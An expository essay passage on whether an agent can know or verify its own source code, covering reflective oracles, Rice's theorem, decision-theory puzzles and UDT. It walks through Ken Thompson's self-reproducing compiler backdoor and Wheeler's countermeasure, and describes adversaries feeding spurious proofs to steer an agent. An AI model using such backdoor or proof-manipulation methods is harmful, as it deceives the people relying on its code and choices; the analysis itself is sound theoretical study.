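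Suppose a contrary program queries the oracle about whether it prints "left" with probability greater than 1/2, then prints "right" if the answer is "yes" and "left" if it is "no". An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If it answered "yes" 60 percent of the time, the program would print "left" with probability 0.4, below 1/2, so the oracle should have answered "no" every time. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer "yes" exactly half the time. The program then prints "left" with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and prove that an oracle exists that is consistent in this way for all programs at once.

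With the oracle, a program can find its own output probabilities without simulating itself. It queries whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1024. The contrary program can use this method too, but the result is only that its chances are even. The method is misleading for a program that never prints anything, such as D, which tries to simulate itself to the end and then do the opposite. The definition requires the probabilities to add up to 1, so the oracle has to assign probability to outputs that D never produces.

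Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to construct a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which fills one gap in the earlier convergence argument. They point out that nobody has yet shown that the other condition, about departures from usual behaviour, holds for any combination of policies and environments.

The oracle also works for several agents that predict each other, but only if they all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. The assumption seems less of a problem for self-prediction, since one agent can use a single oracle for its beliefs about itself and about its environment.

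In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) cite this work and replace Self-AIXI's separate mixtures for itself and its environment with a single mixture. Each hypothesis in it describes a whole universe, including the agent, and their agents use the mixture to predict both their observations and their actions. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the predictions converge to the correct probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a class of hypotheses that meets this condition and also contains every computable universe.

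An agent with a joint model of this kind can learn about others from its own behaviour. If two agents run similar programs, one agent's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. The agent doesn't need to read either program, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions and so get more weight from the start. The agents can also predict each other consistently, even though each prediction must account for the other.

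But no program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a contrary program could compute, without asking the oracle, how likely it was to answer "yes" to the question about that program. The program could then definitely do the less expected thing, which would make the oracle wrong. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some reflective oracles are at least *limit-computable*. A program can make a series of guesses that get arbitrarily close to the right values, but it can't determine how close any of them is. A real agent that used these guesses would eventually have to act on one without knowing whether it was accurate.

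## Can behaviour or an outside reading identify the program?

A proof about a program's output helps an agent predict itself only if the agent is running that program. An agent that doubts the file labelled "your source code" could run it on inputs the agent has already handled and compare the results with what it did at the time.

Comparing a program's outputs with those its supposed source code should produce can expose a wrong label. The altered five-line program, with `n = n + 7`, prints 17 for the input 5, while the text in the file gives 16. A larger agent that contains the altered program and records its outputs will find the difference. Unlike a stored self-description, the recorded outputs depend on the code that ran. The check is slow and, more importantly, a match proves much less than a mismatch.

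### Programs that agree a million times

Here is the five-line program with one more line before the last:

```
text = read()
n = read()
n = n * 2
n = n + 6
if n > 2000006: n = n + 1
print(n)
```

The two programs agree on every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 and differ on the next:

| Input | Original | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,006 | 2,000,006 |
| 1,000,001 | 2,000,008 | 2,000,009 |

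A larger threshold makes the difference appear later, so infinitely many programs fit these million outputs. Infinitely many programs also fit any other finite record, even one without a pattern. We can write a program that uses a table to print the recorded output for each recorded input, and prints a fixed number k for every other input. Each choice of k gives a program with different behaviour, and all of them fit the record.

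Adding tests doesn't help if the program can change between them. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses a similar table to construct successive revisions of a program. The testers add one input at each stage, and each version passes all the tests so far but would fail on the next input. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that such a series is likely to arise by accident.

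An agent can take that into account by giving simpler programs more weight. One common rule halves a program's weight for every bit in its text. The extra line is 208 bits long (26 characters, including the line break), so the original starts with about 4 × 10^62 times the weight of the longer program. All the versions with larger thresholds, written out in digits, add up to less than one part in 10^55. After a million matching outputs, the agent can be nearly certain that it isn't running any of them, provided nobody added such a line on purpose. Someone hiding an instruction would choose a threshold that the tests don't reach.

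The rule helps less with programs that always behave alike. The 50-character program that ends in an ignored `#` is only one character longer than the 49-character original, so it starts with 1/256 of the original's weight. Observing more behaviour will not change that ratio.

### What kind of uncertainty this is

*Three questions about source code uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, discusses whether people are uncertain about their own source code, what kind of uncertainty that is, and how to handle it mathematically. One commenter argued that people are uncertain, because anyone who knew their own source code could upload their mind to a computer, given enough resources, and nobody can do this. Knowing only that your mind is computable doesn't count as knowing its source code, just as knowing which platform a program runs on doesn't count as knowing the program's source code.

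Commenters gave several answers about the kind of uncertainty:

- It is *empirical*, because the facts are in the brain and we only lack scanners that could read them.
- It is *logical*, like not knowing the millionth digit of pi. A person with a complete brain scan would have the information but wouldn't know everything that follows from it.
- It is *indexical*, meaning uncertainty about which of several candidates one is. Even someone who could work out every program that fits their past would have several left, and some of these would act differently in situations that person has never been in.

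Another commenter proposed a separate category, "introspective" uncertainty. Someone also doubted the indexical answer, because indexical uncertainty can affect even a perfect reasoner.

These answers seem compatible, because an agent can lack several kinds of information at once. In the labelled-file case, which text the interpreter is running is an empirical question, and what that text will output is a logical one. The uncertainty becomes indexical if the 49-character and 50-character programs run side by side, because an agent that is one of them could have a complete list of the running programs and still not know which one it is.

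Some participants doubted that a brain has source code, because it has no clear boundary between software and hardware. One asked whether neuron growth or the release of serotonin would be part of the code. Someone replied that any computable mathematical description of a thing could count as its source code. This dispute doesn't arise for a program run by an interpreter.

### Why a limit on length may not leave one candidate

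Another proposal in the thread is to eliminate candidates until one is left. I could do this in principle if I knew the maximum size of my source code, because there would be only finitely many candidates. With 95 printable characters, for example, there are about 6 × 10^197 texts of up to 100 characters.

A person might assume that the size of their body limits the size of their code, but the proposal came with the caveat that this could be false if they live in a simulation like the one in the film *The Matrix*. The limit is an empirical belief, and it can be wrong in the same situations as the agent's belief about its code.

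Even a correct limit may leave more than one candidate. Renaming `n` to `m` throughout the five-line program gives a different text with the same length and behaviour, so no output can eliminate it. Other candidates differ from the original only on inputs that the agent will never meet. For example, the threshold `2000006` in the extra line could be replaced with `9**9**9`, which has the same number of characters but in Python stands for a number with 369,693,100 digits. The program with that line would then agree with the original on every number anyone could type in.

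An agent also can't always tell a candidate program that will never answer from one that is slow. In *On the Amount of Nonconstructivity in the Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, Freivalds and Zeugmann (2010) study a learner that sees the outputs of an unknown program for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and guesses a program after each output. E. Mark Gold had proved that no single learner eventually settles on a correct guess for every unknown program, even if all of them always give an output. Freivalds and Zeugmann show that a learner can do this for such programs if it has an upper limit on the unknown program's number in a list of all programs. A limit on the program's length provides one if the list puts the shortest programs first.

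The learner works by elimination. Suppose it has three candidates:

- A prints 2n + 6 for every n.
- B does the same up to 1,000,000, and from then on prints 2n + 7.
- C prints 2n + 6 for even n and runs forever for odd n.

After receiving the output for input m, the learner runs every candidate on all inputs up to m, for at most m steps each, and removes those that give a wrong answer. If the unknown program is A, the learner eventually removes B. It never removes C, which agrees with A on even numbers and gives no answer on odd ones. The learner therefore combines the remaining candidates into one program that runs them in parallel and prints the first answer. Once B is removed, the combined program is always right.

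This result doesn't let the agent identify its own source code, because the combined program behaves like A but has different text. The learner also can't determine, in general, whether it has finished, because a candidate that has been right so far might still give a wrong answer later.

Freivalds and Zeugmann also describe extra information that would let the learner recognize when it has finished. Each candidate gets one bit, which marks the program if it always answers and no earlier candidate behaves the same way. Here the bits mark A and B but not C. The learner runs only the marked programs until their outputs differ, then picks the one that matches the observed behaviour. No algorithm can compute these bits for every list of programs, so they would have to come from outside. Even with them, the learner finds the earliest program on the list with the right behaviour, which may not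 be the text the agent is running.

### "Does this program do what I do?"

Instead of collecting outputs, an agent might examine a candidate's text and try to work out whether it behaves as the agent does. Suppose a procedure SAME could decide this for any two programs. Let A be the agent's program and Y any program that behaves differently. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program E that uses its own text:

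```
E:  if SAME(E, A) is true, run Y on the input
    otherwise, run A on the input
```

If SAME classifies E as behaving like A, then E behaves like Y, which behaves differently from A. If SAME classifies E as not behaving like A, then E behaves exactly like A. SAME is wrong about E either way, so it can't exist. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "behaves like A", and it holds for every agent A, even one that knows its own code with certainty.

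The agent can still answer the question for many particular programs, such as the two versions of the five-line program that print 2n + 6. If two programs always stop, the agent can also run both on one input after another until their outputs differ. This search will eventually find any difference, but it never ends if there is none.

A limit on running time helps only if it also limits the inputs. For example, a program might read a number n, run some other program for n steps, and print 1 if the other program has stopped and 0 otherwise. Every run ends quickly. But to decide whether it behaves like a program that always prints 0, we would have to decide whether the other program ever stops, which is the halting problem.

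If both programs stop within T steps on every input, and read at most one bit per step, there are at most 2^T input sequences to compare. For T = 32, a computer that compares a million of them per second finishes in about 72 minutes. For T = 64, the same computer needs almost 600,000 years. The question is therefore decidable for an agent with a fixed lifespan, but exhaustive comparison is practical only if that lifespan is very short.

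Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the agent from checking the label on its file, because the label is about the text. But to check it, the agent needs the text that its interpreter is running, and that text has to come from an outside source.

### A report through the agent's own input

The external reader from the LessWrong exchange would be such a source. Suppose a device reads the code that is actually running and sends it to the 49-character program, which compares it with its stored self-description. The answer `True` now means that the self-description matches the report. The answer depends on both the incoming text and the program:

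| Program running | Text that reaches it | Answer about its self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The 49-character original | Its own text | `True`, correctly |
| The 50-character version | Its own text | `False`, correctly |
| The 50-character version | The 49-character text | `True`, wrongly |
| A false copy that prints `True` for every input | Its own text | `True`, wrongly |

In the second row, an honest report reveals the extra `#` because the two programs now receive different inputs. No internal check could reveal it. In the third row, someone has replaced the report on its way to the program, so the program's state is the same as if it were the original and had received an honest report. In the fourth row, the report is honest, but the program's own code ignores it.

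The reader must also examine the code that is actually running. A Python program can open its own source file, but the interpreter has already loaded the code by then. If someone edits the file after the program starts, the program reads the new text while the interpreter runs the old code.

### A compiler with clean source code

For many programs, a *compiler* first translates the text that a programmer wrote into a *binary*, a sequence of instructions for the processor. The processor is then the interpreter, and the binary is the text it reads. The binary can therefore contain a suspicious instruction even when the programmer's file has none.

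Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes how to arrange this, using a C compiler written in C. The binary of such a compiler can keep information that its source code no longer contains. For example, to make the compiler recognise `\v` as a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace 11 with `\v` in the source, because the new binary already translates `\v` to 11.

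Thompson used the same method to hide a backdoor:

1. He added an instruction to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, it would make the program accept a second password that he knew.
2. He added another instruction for when the compiler translated its own source. It would insert both instructions into the new binary, using a self-reproducing program to do so.
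3. He compiled this source, installed the binary, and removed both instructions from the source.

Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the installed binary got another binary with the backdoor. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler would show nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't entirely create yourself. He added that an attacker could do the same with an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels.

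An agent whose compiler inserted hidden instructions could hold an exact copy of the clean source, and even learn from a trustworthy reader that the copy matched the programmer's file, without finding those instructions. A program that reads the binary could find them, but someone could alter that program to leave them out of its report.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes how an outside checker can use a second, trusted compiler to detect the attack. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with the trusted compiler, uses the resulting binary to compile the same source again, and compares the second output with the suspect binary. The first output usually won't match the suspect binary, because the trusted compiler may translate C quite differently. But the first output behaves as the source prescribes, and so does the suspect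 compiler if it hasn't been tampered with. Given the same source, the two should therefore produce identical binaries. Instructions that exist only in the suspect binary would be missing from the checker's second output.

If the binaries match bit for bit, the source accurately represents the suspect binary. The checker still has to read the source, since a backdoor written openly in the source would pass the comparison. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a compiler defect.

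Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), gives a formal proof and applies the technique to four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. It also covers compilers built by an earlier "parent" compiler, for which the checker first compiles the parent's source and then uses the result to compile the suspect's source.

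Wheeler's check works better than storing two copies of a self-description in one program, where a single editor can change both. To defeat the check, an attacker would also have to corrupt the trusted compiler so that it inserts the same hidden instructions. The check is less useful to an agent that performs the comparison itself, because hidden instructions in the agent's binary might make it always report a match.

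### A universe that simulates itself

Distrust of lower levels can extend to the whole physical world. David Wolpert, who proved the result about Laplace's demon, uses the recursion theorem to argue that we could be inside a simulation that we ourselves are running (*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, 2024, revised January 2026).

His model divides a universe into a computer and everything outside it, the environment. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe after t steps if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n. For any fixed t, the recursion theorem gives a program e such that

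⟦e⟧(w) = g(t, w, e) for every starting state w.

If we load e into the computer and let it read the state of the environment, it computes what the whole universe, including the computer itself, will be like at time t.

The argument needs strong assumptions. The universe must be deterministic, an algorithm must be able to compute the universe's future, and the universe must contain a computer that can run any program and extend its memory without limit. Wolpert also treats time as a series of steps and the environment as having finitely many states. He doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions, and notes that the facts of cosmology might rule out such a computer.

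The computer always finishes its calculation after time t, because if it had finished by then, its memory at time t would have to contain a description of both the environment and that same memory, which would make the memory longer than itself. So Wolpert's result is compatible with the bound on self-simulation, which rules out only a finished simulation of the whole run. His definition of simulation is also looser than step-by-step execution, because the computer only has to produce the correct final state. In one example, which Wolpert calls a mild kind of cheating, the computer stores the environment's starting state, counts to t, and only then works out the environment's state at time t. It can easily describe its own memory at time t, because that memory contained little more than the stored state and the counter.

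He concludes that there could be two identical instances of us, one outside the computer and one inside, and that no experiment could tell us which we are. Any experiment we carried out would also take place in the simulation, with the same result. The computer that counts to t doesn't produce the infinite regress of copies inside nested simulations that he also describes, because the simulated period ends before the simulated computer starts its calculation. Even a nested simulation that runs throughout has only finitely many levels at any moment.

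If Wolpert is right, an agent could know its exact source code and still not know which instance of that code it is. His two instances have the same text, so a reader inside the simulation would give the same report as the reader outside. An honest reader can tell the 49-character and 50-character programs apart because their texts differ.

People inside a simulation can learn little from their experience about the program that runs it. Wolpert considers a simulation run on a computer that uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, a method of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. The people inside would see the same laws of physics as people in an unencrypted simulation. Those running the encrypted simulation might be unable in practice to understand the result if they lost the key.

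Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine, for every universe, whether that universe can simulate itself or be simulated by a given universe. He argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a self-simulation that is accurate up to some time will stay accurate, either. If the simulation became inaccurate, the two instances of us would share a past and then "split". He infers that we can never be sure this won't happen to us.

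That inference goes further than Rice's theorem, because someone who knew the laws of a particular universe and the program on its computer might be able to prove that the simulation stays accurate. Without such a proof, people inside would have only their record of the past, and a simulation that had been accurate for a million steps could still be wrong at the next.

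## Does a decision maker need to know its own source code?

An agent that can't check whether the file labelled "your source code" is accurate still has to act. Its doubts about the file would be harmless if it would make the same choices whatever the file contained. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the file's contents can affect those choices, because a UDT agent uses its source code to find the places in the world where something runs or predicts its program. The standard example is a puzzle about a predictor.

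### Newcomb's problem

Omega, a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly, puts two boxes in front of you. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has already set the contents of the boxes. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one.

Causal decision theory, which recommends the action that causes the best results, says to take both boxes, since your choice can no longer change the contents. If you think there is a 1 percent chance that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever the probability. Yet people who take both almost always leave with $1,000, and people who take one leave with $1,000,000.

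*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that if the player is a program, its choice and the contents of the box are linked through its source code. The code determines the choice, and Omega looked at the code before filling the box. Causal decision theory breaks this link because it varies the choice while holding the contents of the box fixed.

UDT keeps the link by treating the world as a program that contains the agent. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) writes Newcomb's problem in roughly this way:

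```
W:  box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1, return box2
    otherwise, return box1 + box2
```

A is the agent's program and A() is its output, which is 1 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. W runs A once for Omega's prediction and once for the actual choice, then returns the money the agent gets.

The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form A() = a → W() = w, and outputs the a with the largest w. It can read two such statements off the text of W:

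- A() = 1 → W() = 1,000,000
- A() = 2 → W() = 1,000

So it outputs 1 and gets $1,000,000. It didn't have to examine A at all, because W calls A by name.

A more realistic Omega would have its own copy of the agent. Suppose the second line of W uses B() instead of A(), where B is a program stored on Omega's computer. From the text of W alone, the agent can now prove only that taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque one. To prove more, it has to compare B with its own source code. If the texts are the same and neither program has any other input, they must give the same output. The agent can then replace B() with A() and prove the two statements above, without knowing what either program will output.

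A wrong self-description can cost the agent money here. Suppose the agent's file contains text so different from B that the agent finds no connection between them. It will probably treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed and take both boxes. Omega's copy, working from the same wrong file, also takes both, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. But if the file were wrong only by an ignored `#` at the end, the agent could prove that the two programs behave alike and still get the $1,000,000.

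### When the agent knows too much

A is deterministic, so either A() = 1 or A() = 2 is false, and the agent is reasoning from a false premise in one of the two cases. In logic, "if P, then Q" is *vacuously* true whenever P is false, so "if 2 + 2 = 5, the Moon is made of cheese" is true. If the agent proved that it won't take the opaque box alone, it could also prove that taking it alone would bring any payoff, such as nothing or a billion dollars.

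Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, explains how this can lead to a bad choice in a world where one action yields 5 and the other yields 10. The agent has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a given statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff". Suppose the agent knows that it tries 5 first for the action that yields 5, and 0 first for the action that yields 10. Let φ be "the agent takes the action that yields 5".

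1. Suppose φ has a proof. Then "the agent doesn't take the 10" has a proof too.
2. So "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" has a proof, because its premise is provably false.
3. The agent tries 0 first for the 10, so it records 0. For the 5 it records 5, which is correct.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5. So if φ has a proof, φ is true.

The agent's formal system can prove all of this, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves φ, and the agent takes the 5 without making a logical mistake or holding a false belief about the world. Step 3 requires the agent to know the order of its own search, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

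Someone else can exploit the same weakness. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The supplier searches for a proof of X, the statement "taking the 5 gives 5, and not taking it gives at most 5". If the supplier finds one, the agent takes the 5, which makes the second half of X vacuously true. So X is true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one. This can also happen by accident. If working out the payoff of 10 requires a long calculation, the genuine proof gets longer but the spurious one doesn't, so a search that tries shorter proofs first may find the spurious one.

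Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy called "playing chicken with the universe". Before it looks at payoffs, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it won't take some action, and if there is, it takes that action immediately. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so a formal system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof. Slepnev applies this to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the system proved both A() = 1 → W() = 42 and A() = 1 → W() = 1,000,000. Together these imply that A() isn't 1, so the rule would make the agent output 1, and the system would have proved a falsehood. The agent can therefore prove only one payoff for each action.

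An agent can get the same protection by trying the highest possible payoff first for every action. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best choice for agents of this simple kind. But he finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

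A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), which describes an earlier version of this agent, asked what the proofs add to a much simpler method, in which the agent replaces every call to itself in the world program with a constant, runs the result, and picks the constant with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the constant 1 gives 1,000,000 and the constant 2 gives 1,000. Vacuous statements cause no problems for this method because it never assumes anything about what A outputs.

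One objection to searching for proofs is that they add little if the calls to the agent are easy to find. But an agent that searches for proofs will also notice any other program in the world that provably returns the same value as it does. I think the agent has to know where its output enters the world, including any computation that is bound to match it. Its source code helps it find those places, and seems to cause trouble only when the agent also uses it to predict which action it will take.

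### Everything with the same experiences

People can't get their own source code by quining, so in the comments on *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, Wei Dai asked how we are supposed to make decisions. He suggested that the consequences of a person choosing an option are the consequences of everything with that person's experiences and memories choosing it. He thought quining might be only a stopgap, and that even AIs would eventually need something like this.

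The thread's example, in which two agents have the same memories but one contains hidden code, is a counterexample. Suppose the two agents, Alice and Bob, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. By Dai's rule, Bob assumes that Alice will do whatever he does, so he compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. But Alice's hidden code makes her defect, and Bob gets 0.

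Bob could allow for this possibility. If Alice has hidden code with probability r and otherwise chooses as he does, cooperating is worth 3(1 − r) and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better as long as r is below 2/3. Bob can ignore the possibility that he has hidden code himself, because his deliberation would then make no difference. The counterexample refutes the claim that agents with the same experiences always act alike, but Bob only needs them to act alike often enough for cooperating to be worth more than defecting.

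A bigger difficulty is that Bob would have to recognize which things in the world have his experiences. Dai acknowledged that this requires a method, which nobody had developed, for working out from an external description of a mathematical object what it feels like to be that object.

### Identity by origin

In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that source code is the wrong basis for identity even for agents that have access to it. Kosoy introduces the *anti-Newcomb problem*, in which Omega simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, rather than simulating the player, and fills the opaque box if that agent would take only one box. To a UDT agent this is the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theory agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. A UDT agent would therefore turn itself into a different kind of agent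 beforehand if it could.

Kosoy thinks the problem is that the agent uses too little information to define itself. She argues that the programmers who build a robot know where it is, so they have no reason to let it count something else as itself just because that thing runs the same code. She therefore considers a *precursor*, a program that outputs the agent, or *successor*. The successor works out which policy would have had the best consequences if the precursor had built that policy into it as a lookup table (a list with an output for every possible input), and then follows that policy. This calculation refers to the precursor but not to the successor's own text, so it doesn't need quining.

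Lookup tables quickly become unmanageable, since a table for 300-bit inputs would need about 2 × 10^90 rows. Kosoy also describes a version that searches through programs within a time limit, and another that considers only the input the agent actually received. The second version fails on problems where the agent's response to other inputs matters.

The successor does need a description of its precursor. Kosoy admits that a human programmer can't realistically write a formal model of herself into an AI. Kosoy planned to use a generic precursor instead, defined partly by the AI's hardware. But an agent can't verify a description of its origin from inside either, so this approach replaces an unverified description of the agent's source code with an unverified description of its precursor.

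Dai raised a different problem. A successor with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and find out which policy it built in. The successor would then know that "the precursor built in some other policy" is false, so it would again be reasoning from a premise it knows to be false. Kosoy suggested that the successor evaluate consequences using only as much computing power as the precursor had, and use the rest to search through more policies.

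Another commenter feared that agents identified by origin would no longer cooperate with their copies. Kosoy replied that they would still cooperate if their precursors were symmetric. They might not cooperate with a copy that existed by coincidence, but she argued that a rational precursor wouldn't want them to.

Several commenters thought the anti-Newcomb problem proved too much, because we can construct a problem that penalises any algorithm we like. One imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys every machine that runs a particular algorithm before it can act. Kosoy answered that this world punishes the agent whatever it decides. She wants a theory that does well when the payoff depends only on the agent's decisions, and considers the anti-Newcomb problem to be of this kind. But as another commenter pointed out, the agent that Omega simulates is in a special position, because only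 its choice affects the contents of the box:

| Player | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Any agent whose choice is independent of UDT's | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

A UDT agent takes the better of the two results in its row. A builder who knows that Omega will simulate UDT no matter who plays should still build an agent from the other row. I think one side is asking what an agent should do, and the other is asking which agent to build. Kosoy essentially says this when she defines the correct algorithm as the one a rational precursor would choose.

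Kosoy also considers a harder case, in which Omega penalises any player whose decision matches that of the correct theory, whichever theory that is. A deterministic theory always loses. If the theory picks at random among ten options, every player has a 1 in 10 chance of a match, and no other agent does better. A commenter objected that Omega could penalise particular probabilities instead. Kosoy's solution to the hardest version of this needs random bits that the agent shares with its copies but Omega can't see, which the commenter thought defeated the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy accepts that no theory is best for every problem, but says the problems her approach still covers include Newcomb's.

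### If the agent had acted otherwise

A world in which a program outputs something other than its actual output is as impossible as one in which 2 + 2 = 5. Soares and Fallenstein call suppositions about such impossible worlds *counterpossibles*, and argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment has to deal with them. Jessica Taylor has proposed a way to avoid counterpossibles.

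In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A, then chooses between actions X and Y and takes X. Later it simulates A with the same observations and finds that A outputs X. This makes it hard to explain how the robot could have taken Y, because logic determines A's output for those observations, and a world in which A outputs Y would be contradictory.

Taylor thinks the robot is imagining the wrong world. Source code determines a program's whole policy. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its source code would have been different too, say B. It would never have learned that its source code was A. A robot with source code B can take Y without contradiction.

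In the world where the agent can take 5 or 10, suppose it has proved that program A takes the 5. It can then prove vacuously that A would get 0 if it took the 10. On Taylor's view this proof is irrelevant, because an agent that took the 10 would be running a different program, which would get 10. So the agent can know exactly what A does without playing chicken.

The drawback is that the agent's earlier observations depend on its later choices, since a robot disposed to take Y would have read a different text. Taylor accepts this and thinks that assuming otherwise led to the contradiction.

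A critic objected that Taylor had only moved the contradiction further back. The programmers wrote A, and if everything that led them to write A stays the same, they can't have written B. Taylor replied that in the imagined world they did write B, so something about the process must have been different. If we keep going back, we eventually reach different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events, and the whole history is consistent.

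The critic then argued that this history might be too different to be useful. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always given a reward of 10. To consider going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. Such versions might exist mostly in strange worlds where going right gives 100, so the agent would go right for a reward that doesn't exist in its own world. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimizer choosing the worse option, and that the agent should instead suppose it isn't a perfect optimizer. The critic then found the idea more plausible but still expected it to fail here. I agree with the critic, because the agent can find a world easier to imagine without learning anything from it about the rewards in its own.

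Someone else suggested making B identical to A except that it outputs Y in this one situation, which would keep the imagined world close to the real one. Taylor agreed that this was one way to apply her idea, though she had earlier noted that some problems could punish programs for such special cases. She also conceded that her approach doesn't settle which program B is, and that the theory isn't worked out yet.

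Another objection is that the robot might have read a false text. If someone shows it "A" regardless of which code it is running, a robot that took Y would have had different source code, as Taylor says, but would still have read "A". If the robot takes X after reading "A" and Y after reading "B", a person who wants it to take Y can show it "B". Taylor's claim that a different policy requires different source code still holds, because it is a matter of logic, but the claim that the robot would have *read* something different assumes that the text it reads reliably matches its code.

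When a commenter complained that Taylor assumed perfect knowledge of the source code, she replied that without it there is no obvious reason to consider impossible worlds. That seems right. A robot that isn't sure it is running A can suppose that it takes Y without contradicting anything it knows, so its ignorance is less of a handicap than it appeared.

### Which decisions depend on the exact code

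For many decisions, an agent needs to know almost nothing about its program. In an example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and is scored for accuracy. The best probability for red is the share of red balls left in the urn, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. Nothing else in this world runs or predicts the AI, so it only has to know that its answers determine its score.

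Some self-knowledge is useful to an agent facing a predictor, but that knowledge can be rough. If the predictor, Omega, is right with probability p, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000. Taking one box is better when p is above 50.05 percent. An agent could estimate p from Omega's record with similar agents, without reading any source code.

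The agent does have to know why the predictions are right. In a related puzzle, a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but deciding not to smoke doesn't change whether a person has the gene. Omega's prediction, however, depends on how the agent decides. A rough self-model has to distinguish these cases, but it needn't include the agent's full program. *notes on can you control the past* imagines Omega's little sister Omicron, who can't work out what you would draw but can easily tell whether you'll take one box. She only has to model how you make that one simple decision, and you only have to know that she does so correctly.

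An agent that knows it was copied an hour ago can expect the copy to choose as it does in the same situation, even if neither has seen their source code. But if the world also contains many near-copies, the agent needs an exact description of its own source code to determine which of them will match its choice.

The exact text matters most when programs read each other. Suppose an opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. A copy with one extra `#` at the end behaves like the original, but the opponent defects against it. If the copy uses the original's text as its self-description, it will wrongly predict cooperation. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, so the extra character doesn't affect it. An agent facing FairBot can therefore manage with a self-description that gets its behaviour right but not its exact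 text.
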